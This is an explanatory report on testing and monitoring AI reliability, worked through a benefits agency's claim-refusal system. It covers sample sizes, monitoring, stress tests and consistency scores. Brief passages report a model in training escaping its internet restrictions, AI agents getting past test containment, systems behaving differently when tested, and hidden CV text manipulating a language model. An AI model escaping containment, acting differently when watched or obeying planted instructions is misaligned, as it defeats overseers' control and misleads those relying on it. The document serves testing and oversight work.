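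Other failures will be unexpected. For these, RS2 requires a plan for rolling the system back to an earlier version and an estimate of how long that would take everywhere the system runs. The team also estimates how long it would take to switch off a single feature. The agency can use these times to estimate the harm a delay would cause. Its system recommends about 40 refusals each working day, so if a faulty update makes one in ten of them wrong, each working day of delay adds about four wrongful refusals.

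Stopping a fault can take much longer than noticing it. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model, still in training, got round the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. An agency that tests its alerts should also test how quickly someone with authority responds to them, including at weekends.

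A rollback does not help people whose claims the faulty version has already refused. The agency can find them only if it recorded which version handled each claim, and someone then has to reopen their files. RS2 includes telling customers, partners and end users about newly discovered failures. In a benefits system, the customer is the agency and the end user is usually a caseworker, so a supplier could notify everyone on that list without any claimant hearing about the failure.

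### How much evidence a rate needs

Suppose the agency allows one wrong refusal in every 1,000 refusals. To work out how many it must check, let *p* be the true rate of wrong refusals and assume for now that the cases are independent. The chance that *n* checked refusals include no wrong ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the agency rules out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out therefore satisfies

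(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 checked refusals without a failure. Lijo uses the exact form of the same calculation to find how many clean drafts someone should see before they stop checking an AI system's work. For a limit of 0.85%, they should see 352 clean drafts.

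The 95% confidence in this result means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would get through 3,000 cases without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system meets the limit.

If the caseworkers find one wrong refusal, the agency needs a larger sample. It now has to include the chance of exactly one failure in the equation:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

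For small *p* the solution is *np* ≈ 4.74, so the agency needs to check about 4,740 refusals. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Wrong refusals found | Refusals to check for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Refusals to check for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

The agency should choose its row in advance. If it plans to check 3,000 refusals but extends the test to 4,740 after finding one error, the system gets a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

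Suppliers might reasonably object that the test is too hard on good systems. A system that wrongly refuses one person in 2,000 has half the error rate the agency allows, but it would have only about a 22% chance of making 3,000 refusals without an error. Checking more cases and allowing a few errors makes the test fairer to such systems, but it takes longer. If it takes an hour to re-decide a claim properly, even 3,000 claims would occupy one caseworker for 400 working days. The checkers will also miss some errors. If they overlook one wrongful refusal in five, the agency would need to check 3,750 refusals and find no errors to support the same conclusion.

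A clean sample supports a claim only about the mix of cases it contains. If people with irregular earnings make up 5% of refusals, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of theirs. A clean result for those 150 rules out only error rates above 3/150, or 2%. The agency would see about 500 such refusals a year, so it would need six years' worth to show an error rate of at most one in 1,000 for couriers and others with irregular earnings. Until it has that evidence, sending their claims to a caseworker seems easier to justify than relying on an overall pass.

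Very strict limits are impractical to test in this way. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 refusals without an error, which is three years of the agency's work. For a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, an aircraft manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. Manufacturers instead analyze the design. They estimate how often each part fails and add backups that fail independently, so that a part and its backup are very unlikely to fail at the same time.

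Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates in this way for AI, unless there is evidence that the parts fail independently. They cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the agency uses a second copy of its model to check the first, and each copy misreads 1% of payslips. If the errors were independent, both would misread the same payslip one time in 10,000. But the second copy may well misread the same bad scans as the first, and then both would misread close to 1% of payslips.

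### When failures come in clusters

Clustering also weakens the rule of three, which assumes that cases are independent. In an extreme example, the agency's 3,000 refusals depend on 60 benefit rules, with 50 refusals under each, and the system gets either all 50 right or all 50 wrong. The agency then has only 60 independent observations, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20 (3/60).

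Dependence is usually weaker than this. Survey statisticians often allow for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With 50 refusals per rule and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45. The 3,000 refusals then provide about as much information as 870 independent ones, so finding no errors supports an upper limit of roughly one in 290 on the error rate. The adjustment is only approximate when the sample contains no errors, and nobody can estimate the correlation from such a sample. Testers can still reduce the problem by spreading their sample over many rules, offices and months.

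Pan and colleagues give a real example of how uneven data can change a conclusion. They reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported from tests of self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. In a disengagement the car leaves autonomous mode, which is usually much less serious than a crash. They modelled each company's monthly number of disengagements, allowing for the miles driven, and estimated a slope, the monthly change in the logarithm of disengagements per mile. A negative slope means that the rate fell over time.

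The researchers started with a Poisson model, in which events occur independently and the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times the expected value. To correct for the extra variation, the researchers multiplied the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the slope, by the square root of 2.03, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016.

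| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope per month | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo's estimated trend is a fall of about 2% a month in disengagements per mile. The evidence was borderline even before the correction, when the 95% confidence interval just reached zero. After the correction, the interval ran from a monthly fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%, so the apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from no change. Waymo's cars may still have been improving, but Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor them instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI held after the correction.

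The correction increases the uncertainty but doesn't explain the extra variation. Changes in the fleet or the routes may have caused it, and the monthly totals also don't show differences between individual cars. The count also leaves out dangerous driving that nobody interrupted. Similarly, counting successful appeals misses some wrongful refusals.

The table also shows why counts need a denominator. Waymo reported the most disengagements but had the lowest rate per mile, while Zoox reported only 58 and had by far the highest rate. Similarly, a benefits office may receive the most complaints because it handles the most claims.

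### Why evidence expires, and how monitoring renews it

A clean result from 3,000 refusals holds only for the version and conditions tested, and some changes will happen without the agency or the supplier knowing. For example, a delivery company may redesign its payslips, or a field in the wage-record database might be renamed, so that the system finds a blank and treats it as zero income.

Pan and colleagues therefore recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting the affected parts. The agency doesn't have the resources to re-decide 3,000 claims after each monthly update, so it could keep a fixed set of claims with known answers, run them after every change, and reserve the full test for a new model or a major change in the law. Running the fixed set takes little work and will catch some obvious faults. But it can't provide a new estimate of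 the error rate, because passing the same cases again shows little about how the system handles new ones.

RS3 requires routine monitoring. The team lists its sources of information, including automatic alerts, customer reports and feedback from the public. For each source, it decides which events to watch, how often to review them and how quickly to respond. It also keeps repeating the evaluations it ran before release. If the system encounters a new condition, such as the redesigned payslip, the team must either test and support that condition or list it as unsupported. If evidence shows the system is unfit for one of its uses, Microsoft requires the team to withdraw that use from its customer materials and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

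Some of this information is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the incoming cases and tracking how often the system declines to answer or people override it. A fall in overrides could mean the system has improved or caseworkers have stopped looking carefully. The agency can use these figures to decide where to look, but it still needs people to re-decide a random sample of refusals to know the error rate.

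Suppose the limit on wrong refusals is one in 1,000 and the agency re-decides a random sample of 100 cases each month. If an update raises the share of wrong refusals to 2%, the first month's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the share rises only to 0.5%, five times the limit, that chance is 39%, and there is a 22% chance that three months pass without a warning. Even when the system is exactly at the limit, the sample will include an error in about one month in ten, so an agency that shut the system down after every error would do so about once a year without good reason.

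Pan and colleagues advise choosing a detection method according to the consequences of false alarms and of late detection. The agency might search for the cause and for similar claims after one error, and roll the system back after two errors in three months. A system at the limit would make two or more errors in fewer than 4% of quarters, while one that got 2% of refusals wrong would almost always make at least two.

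Fixing a fault changes the system, so the repair needs testing too. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing the failure rate before and after each repair, as engineers do for machinery. This works well for large improvements but poorly for small ones. If a repair cut the rate of wrong refusals from one in 200 to one in 400, the agency would need to check roughly 9,000 refusals from before the repair and another 9,000 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 100 checks a month, each set would take nearly eight years.

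## Testing under unusual and extreme conditions

A random sample of refusals can show roughly how often the benefits agency's system goes wrong in ordinary use. It is less useful for finding out how the system behaves when an employer redesigns its payslips or the wage-record database is unavailable, because the sample may not include claims processed under those conditions. Testers therefore also create unusual conditions on purpose, which engineers call stress testing. A stress test can reveal a way the system fails, but the agency needs other data to estimate how often that failure will happen.

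### Kinds of outlier condition

An outlier condition is an input or circumstance that is rare or absent in the data developers used to build and test a system. The table sorts these conditions into six kinds because they call for different tests and responses.

| Kind | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid but rare case | A grandmother claims benefits for three grandchildren she is raising | Decide correctly, since the rules cover her |
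| Input outside the operating range | A hospital runs a child's scan through a tool built for adults | Decline to give a result |
| Distribution shift | A hospital buys a scanner whose images look different | Keep performing, or stop until someone has retested it |
| Fault in a tool or data feed | The wage-record database returns a blank instead of an income | Pause the claim and report the fault |
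| Rare combination of ordinary factors | A loan applicant changed name, job and address in the same month | Decide correctly or pass the case to a person |
| Deliberate manipulation | A job applicant hides text in a CV telling a language model to rate it highly | Ignore the instruction and alert a person |

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build a system and the cases it now handles. It affects many cases at once, and each may look ordinary. If a large factory closes, the agency will receive hundreds of claims that mention redundancy pay, and a small weakness in how the system treats redundancy pay will matter much more.

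Manipulation differs from the other kinds because its frequency depends on whether it works. A misprint that confuses the system stays as rare as misprints are, but a trick that gets claims approved can spread through an online forum within days. Researchers often study a narrow version of this problem, the adversarial input. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) defines it as an altered input *x*\* that is very close to a real input *x* but produces a different output. To find one, testers solve

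minimise ‖*x*\* − *x*‖ subject to *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the system and the bars measure the size of the change. For a loan application, this could mean looking for the smallest edit to the job title that turns a refusal into an approval. The search may need thousands of runs, and it will miss cruder methods, because a forged payslip can be very different from the real one.

### Why a random sample misses them

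If one refusal in 2,000 involves an employer that has just redesigned its payslips, the agency's sample of 3,000 refusals could easily contain none. Combinations of factors are rarer still. If three unrelated factors each occur in 5% of refusals, all three will occur together in one refusal in 8,000, and about 69% of samples of 3,000 would contain no such case.

A larger sample would help with rare cases, but no sample of past claims can include a payslip design that doesn't exist yet. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first, then testing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. That order seems right, because an agency that started with unusual cases could spend weeks on them before noticing that its system gets ordinary ones wrong.

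### Boundary tests, damaged inputs and faults

Boundary tests are the easiest place to start. For each limit in the benefit rules, testers write one claim just below the limit, one exactly on it and one just above. They do the same for dates, such as the day before and the day after a rule changes, and for the edges of the operating range. An experienced caseworker can supply the right answers in a few days. The method only covers written limits, but a system built from past decisions may have picked up unwritten ones. For example, it might treat anyone who has moved house three times in a year as suspicious.

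To test how a system handles damaged inputs, testers take an old claim whose right answer they know, change one thing and run it again. They might blur the payslip, change the date format or reword the claimant's letter, none of which should affect the recommendation. Increasing the damage in steps also shows whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly. Testers also need changes that *should* affect the answer, such as replacing the payslip with one that shows an income above the limit, because otherwise a system that ignored payslips would pass every payslip test.

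Fault injection applies the same idea to the software around the system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run tasks normally and then repeat them while tools time out or return errors. They also rename the settings a tool expects and change the order of its data. A robust system should retry or switch to another method instead of abandoning the task.

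The agency could make its database stop replying, leave out a field, or return a wrong value. Wrong values are probably the most dangerous, because a database that stops replying at least produces an error message, whereas an income wrongly returned as zero looks like the record of somebody who is out of work. These tests require engineers and a separate copy of the surrounding software, which a small agency may not have. They also cover only the faults that someone thought to inject.

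### What stress tests of medical models found

Several research groups have recently applied these methods to language models that answer medical questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six models on questions that pair a short case description with one or more medical images. On 743 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5 answered 80.9% correctly with the images and 67.6% without them.

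That result could mean that the text often contains enough information to answer the question. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Gu and colleagues suggest that models were using patterns in the wording or had memorized questions that had appeared online. In either case, the benchmark score would overstate how well a model reads images.

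GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same questions without images, because it often declined to answer. Declining would be the right response for a real patient whose scan had failed to load, but the benchmark counted it as a failure. The prompts also discouraged declining by telling every model to reply only with one of the options.

In another test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The model may have been relying on familiar pairs of images and answers, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret, which could explain part of the fall.

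The abstract's claim that leading models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes" is less convincing. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. With images, as the model would normally be used, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. Of the five models in this test, only o4-mini did worse with images after the shuffle, by about three percentage points.

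Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, used written cases closer to what patients say. They gave seven models 240 cases, each in a clean version and a version with one complication, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or events out of order. The models performed similarly on the clean versions, where five of the seven made only one mistake in 40 cases when asked which problem was most urgent.

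In practical terms, the models differed most when patients contradicted their own test results. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right in the clean version, and DeepSeek reversed 6%. The comparison used 40 cases, and GPT-5 made only nine reversals. The other three leading models kept the right answer in five of those nine cases, so those five could probably be solved. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it too willing to believe patients, but they didn't test this.

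They also report a 7.8-fold gap between models on an index of how well they extracted information from noisy text. The gap is less alarming than it sounds because the index also rewards short answers, so a wordy model can score badly even if it finds every important fact.

A low rate of reversals can also be misleading. One model in the study, which its developers had compressed to run on cheaper hardware, reversed only 5% of its right answers about contradictory patients but scored very poorly at extracting information. The researchers conclude that its judgments were "absent, not stable". This seems too strong, because the two results come from different tasks and the model kept about 95% of its right answers on one. But the general warning is sound, since a benefits system that refused everybody would never change its recommendation under stress. Testers should therefore always report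 how many answers are right under stress, as well as how many changed.

In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) put nine models under escalating pressure to abandon a correct diagnosis. Models that were good at diagnosis did not always keep their correct answers under this pressure. Extra training nearly eliminated these reversals. A hospital would want to know whether the retrained model still changes its diagnosis when a patient mentions a symptom that does point to a different condition.

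### Combinations and generated cases

All the tests above change one thing at a time, so they miss failures that occur only when two or more conditions combine. For example, the benefits system might handle a poor scan or a changed surname alone, but fail to match a claimant to her wage record when both occur.

Suppose the agency wants to test five factors that shouldn't affect entitlement: a poor scan, a changed surname, a new payslip layout, documents in an unusual order and a slow reply from the database. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Testers can halve the work by running only the 16 combinations in which none, two or four of the factors are present. These 16 include every combination of any four factors, so the test will include any three conditions that together cause a failure. They leave out claims with exactly one factor, which the simpler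 tests already cover.

Running fewer tests matters more as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so testers would usually run only enough tests to cover every pair or trio of factors.

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a larger experiment of this kind by Lian and colleagues, who studied how the mix of classes in the training data affects a system that sorts cases into three classes. They tried seven mixes, from 98% of one class to equal thirds, with two algorithms and two datasets, making 28 set-ups. Equal mixes generally gave better results. But on one dataset, both algorithms did best with extra examples of one class, which a test on the other dataset alone would not have shown.

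Testers can also generate whole cases with a program that picks a family type, a work history and a set of documents, then writes a complete claim. This can produce thousands of claims quickly, but somebody has to work out the right answer to each. Using another language model for this is risky because it may misapply the same benefit rule as the system it is checking.

It is also hard to know when to stop testing. If there were 100 equally common types of claim and the program chose among them at random, it would need about 519 claims on average to produce every type at least once. The formula is *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), where *n* is the number of types. If some types are much rarer than others, the program needs far more claims. Testers can avoid this by choosing types from a list, but then they test only the types they listed.

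Evidence from self-driving cars gives some idea of how far to trust simulated cases. Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, so more than a third were false alarms. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, so about one in 15 missed a real problem. Missed problems would be worse for a benefits agency, because engineers can investigate a false alarm but nobody investigates a test that passed.

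### New sites and groups of people

The best-known example of a system that did much worse outside its developer's tests is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, and guessing would give 0.5.

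Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and clinically unhelpful. Testing at a new site can therefore reveal a bad definition of failure as well as a distribution shift.

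The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to a later study of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These hospitals probably need the warnings most. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several independent checks. A hospital that relied on the best of these results could have been using a model that did no better than chance on its own patients.

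Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on local records, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how the training uses clinical criteria for sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site.

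The sites still differed considerably. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those in line with each group's underlying rate of sepsis.

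This is encouraging, but all four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. Doctors also received the model's alerts during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, and this could have made the model appear more accurate. The effect was probably small, because the number of sepsis cases stayed close to earlier levels.

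Local tests like these take months and need cases with known outcomes, which a new site may not have. They also don't help if nobody acts on the results. In August 2025, four years after the first study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

### Accelerated testing

Manufacturers often can't wait for a product to fail in normal use, so they run it hotter or harder and calculate its normal lifetime from the results. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* adapts this method to AI in three ways.

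Use-rate acceleration means running the system more often. Driving a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20 will produce failures sooner, and the benefits agency could process a year of old claims over a weekend. This is easy to do with software, but it mostly repeats ordinary conditions. Input-data acceleration uses harder or lower-quality inputs, such as photos of identical twins for a face-recognition system. Environment acceleration changes the surroundings, such as by driving a car in heavy snow or connecting the benefits system to a database that keeps failing.

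Failures under these conditions will be much more common than in normal use, so testers need a way to convert the results. The simplest method is a weighted average:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p* is the error rate in normal use, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the rates under each condition, and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the shares of normal cases in which each condition occurs.

Suppose testers disconnect the wage-record database and run 40 claims from people who qualify. Instead of pausing, the system recommends refusing 12 of them, or 30%. According to the agency's logs, the database fails to reply for about one claim in 1,000. About 89,400 claimants qualify each year, so this fault will affect roughly 89 of them, and the system will wrongly recommend refusing about 27. Because testers tried only 40 claims, the true number could reasonably be anywhere from 16 to 40. The fault affects few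 claims, but it could account for more than a tenth of the 200 wrongful refusals.

This calculation works because the agency can look up how often the database fails. It has no such figure for artificially blurred payslips, because nobody knows how many real payslips look like that. In such cases, a stress test can show that a weakness exists and that a repair has fixed it, but any estimate of how often the weakness matters will be mostly guesswork.

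### Noticing an unfamiliar case

No list of tests covers everything, so it helps if the system can recognise when a case is unlike those it was built on. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A common method represents each case as a list of numbers, then measures how far the case is from the average of each group the system already knows:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the case's list of numbers, *μ* is the average for a group, and *Σ* describes how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The detector flags the case if its distance *d* to the nearest group is above a chosen threshold.

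The *Σ* term lets the method catch unusual combinations. Suppose that hours worked and monthly pay have a correlation of 0.8 among ordinary claimants. One claimant is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, which gives a distance of about 1.6. Another is 1.5 above average in hours but 1.5 below in pay, which gives a distance of about 4.7. Neither of her figures is strange alone, but together they might mean that the system has misread a payslip or that her employer is underpaying her.

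*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* includes a demonstration in which a system trained on handwritten digits, without any 0s or 1s, could largely separate those two from the digits it was trained on. Unfamiliar benefits claims will be harder to separate from familiar ones because the two usually have much in common.

The agency also has to choose the detector's threshold. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary claims, caseworkers will receive about 1,000 false alarms a year, or four each working day. A higher threshold would reduce their work, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar claims.

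When the detector fires, the system should withhold its recommendation and send the claim to a caseworker with a note of what looked unusual. Any existing payments should continue in the meantime. The system should never treat unfamiliarity as a reason to refuse a claim, since that would penalize people for having lives unlike the cases it was developed on. The agency should also count the flags. A sudden rise from one office or employer may well be the first sign of a distribution shift, and the agency could then suspend recommendations for that group until it has tested them.

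Withholding a result also has drawbacks. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new sepsis model's scores during the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. This limit is sensible, but 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so staff had to identify those patients without a usable score.

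Detectors also miss some of the most harmful failures, because they measure how unusual a case is, not whether the answer is wrong. If Parliament changes a benefit rule, the next day's claims will look the same as before, so an outdated system will get them wrong and the detector won't flag them. A blank income field that becomes a zero would probably go unflagged too, since many real claimants have no income.

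### A small test plan for the benefits agency

The agency could combine these methods in a plan of 500 runs. Testers would start with 40 old claims from people who qualified, including ten with irregular earnings. They would choose these claims from several offices and leave out any that the supplier used to build the system.

| Test | What testers do | Runs | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
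| Unaltered claims | Run the 40 claims unchanged | 40 | Every recommendation is right, and no more than two claims go to a caseworker |
| Boundaries | Write three claims around each of ten limits | 30 | Every recommendation is right, and claims outside the operating range go to a caseworker |
| Damaged inputs | Blur each payslip slightly, then badly | 80 | The recommendation stays right or the claim goes to a caseworker |
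| Changes that matter | Replace each payslip with one showing too high an income | 40 | The recommendation changes to refusal |
| Faults | Make the database silent, blank or return another person's record | 120 | The system pauses the claim |
| Combinations | Run 16 combinations of five factors on ten of the claims | 160 | The recommendation stays right or the claim goes to a caseworker |
| New layout | Copy 20 payslips into an employer's new design | 20 | The recommendation stays right or the claim goes to a caseworker |
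| Manipulation | Alter payslips or hide instructions in ten claims | 10 | The claim goes to a caseworker |

A system that sends every claim to a caseworker would fail on the unaltered claims, and one that recommends payment for everyone would fail on the claims with changes that matter.

Computing time would cost very little. Most of the expense would be establishing the right answers to the 40 old claims and the 30 new ones, which might take one caseworker about nine days at an hour per claim. The other tests reuse the old claims, so testers can work out the right answers from what they changed. The plan is far quicker than re-deciding 3,000 refusals, but it can't replace that larger test, because 500 deliberately awkward runs don't provide an error rate for normal use.

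The agency should treat any failure in the fault tests as a defect and require a repair, however rare the fault. It should do the same for boundary errors, because a system that misapplies an income limit will do so for everyone whose income is near that limit. Failures on badly blurred payslips are less clear-cut. If the system refuses two out of 40 claims with such payslips, the agency might reasonably block poor scans at upload instead of asking the supplier to rebuild the model.

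### Where stress tests can mislead

The conditions invented for a stress test may not resemble real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, using systems that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained 18 versions on images from one manufacturer's scanners and measured how performance changed on images from another's. They then checked whether stress tests on the original images would have predicted that change.

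Simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur poorly predicted the real change in performance. The best of these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When performance fell, all of them underestimated the fall. The researchers also used a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, and predictions from those images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change. For breast scans, the correlation was lower, at 0.69, and the redrawn images often underestimated the fall.

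This is strong evidence against relying on simple image filters. But Stammel and colleagues trained the better method, a generative model, partly on images from the second scanner, so a hospital can't use it to prepare for a scanner that nobody has images from. The benefits agency has an easier task because it can ask a large employer for a sample of its new payslip before the change and copy old claims into that design. This is likely to be more informative than blurring the old payslips.

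It is also hard to choose how severe the damage should be. A slight blur may have no effect, while a heavy one may make a payslip unreadable even to caseworkers. One practical rule is to stop increasing the damage when experienced caseworkers can no longer decide the claim from the document, because the only right response then is to ask for a better copy.

A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A language model could behave differently without anyone intending it, because it responds to whatever is in its input. Invented claims often contain clues that they are tests, such as perfectly round incomes or obviously made-up names. Testers can reduce this risk by adapting real claims and removing any mention of a test. They should also compare the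 results with independently checked live decisions of the same type. If the system does much better on the test claims, the agency should rely on the live results.

Finally, a test can itself cause harm if it isn't properly separated from live services. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests, including some in 2026, in which AI agents got past their containment or used an open network connection and affected real systems. At a benefits agency, a test refusal could stop a real family's payment, or thousands of rapid test queries could slow the wage-record database for every office that uses it. The test system should therefore run on copied records with the names changed, and it should have no technical means of sending letters or altering payments. Someone who can stop the test immediately should also be watching it.

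## Measuring consistency and robustness

The test plan for the benefits agency has testers run most claims only once under each condition. One run isn't enough, because systems built on language models often give different answers to the same file. Such a system may recommend paying a claim on Tuesday and refusing it on Wednesday, although nobody has changed the claim, the rules or the software. Testers measure consistency by running the same case several times under the same conditions, and robustness by changing the conditions and checking how well the system still performs.

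Much of the recent research on consistency and robustness is about AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a database. The agency's system is an agent if it chooses which records to look up before making a recommendation.

### Scoring repeated runs

One system might always solve the same eight of ten tasks and always fail the other two, while another has an 80% chance of solving any of the ten each time it tries. Both succeed 80% of the time on average, so testers need other measures to tell them apart.

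If a system has probability *p* of solving a task and its runs are independent, three scores are useful:

- pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
- pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, is *p*ᵏ.
- Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)².

Testers work out each score for every task and then average it over the tasks.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
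|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic system almost always solves a task at least once in five attempts, but it succeeds on all five only a third of the time.

pass@*k* suits work in which somebody can recognise a right answer. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. The benefits agency can't do this, because if it already knew which recommendation was right it wouldn't need the system. pass^*k* is closer to what it needs. If five claimants have identical circumstances, pass^5 is the chance that the system gets all five claims right.

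*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability directly as the share of tasks that succeed in every run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting average success, pass@*k* and pass^*k* together, because none of them can replace the others. In its comparison of a model before and after extra training, average success improved and pass^*k* appeared to rise, but pass@*k* stayed similar for larger *k*. The training probably made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

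Rabanser and colleagues developed the outcome consistency score for their study of AI agents. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. The score is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = 1 − 4*p* + 4*p*² = (2*p* − 1)²

It also equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. Two runs of the erratic system disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), which gives 0.36. At the agency, about a third of pairs of identical claimants would get one right recommendation and one wrong one.

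A system that fails every time also scores 1, so a consistency figure means little without the success rate. The score records only success or failure, so a system that wrongly calculated an award as £60 on one run and £90 on the next would also score 1.

Steady errors are easier to deal with in one way, because testers can identify the two tasks the steady system can't do and send similar cases to a caseworker. The erratic system's errors could turn up anywhere, but repetition reduces them. If the agency ran each claim five times and took the majority answer, the erratic system would be right 94% of the time, while the steady system would stay at 80%. However, voting costs five times as much, and it lowers accuracy on any claim the system usually gets wrong. For example, a 40% chance of a right answer would fall to 32%.

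### What five runs can show

Five runs per task is a common compromise between cost and precision, but it means a task can score only 1 (all runs agree), 0.36 (one differs) or 0.04 (two differ). Small samples also make systems look more consistent than they are, because a few runs can agree by luck. A system that decided by tossing a coin has a true consistency of 0, but would score 0.20 on average with five runs per task. The erratic system would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

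The score's original formula gave zero to every task on which the runs weren't unanimous, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results of Rabanser and colleagues' study. A system that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the current version uses the formula above. Consistency figures from the first version, which ran from 30% to 75%, cannot be compared with current ones.

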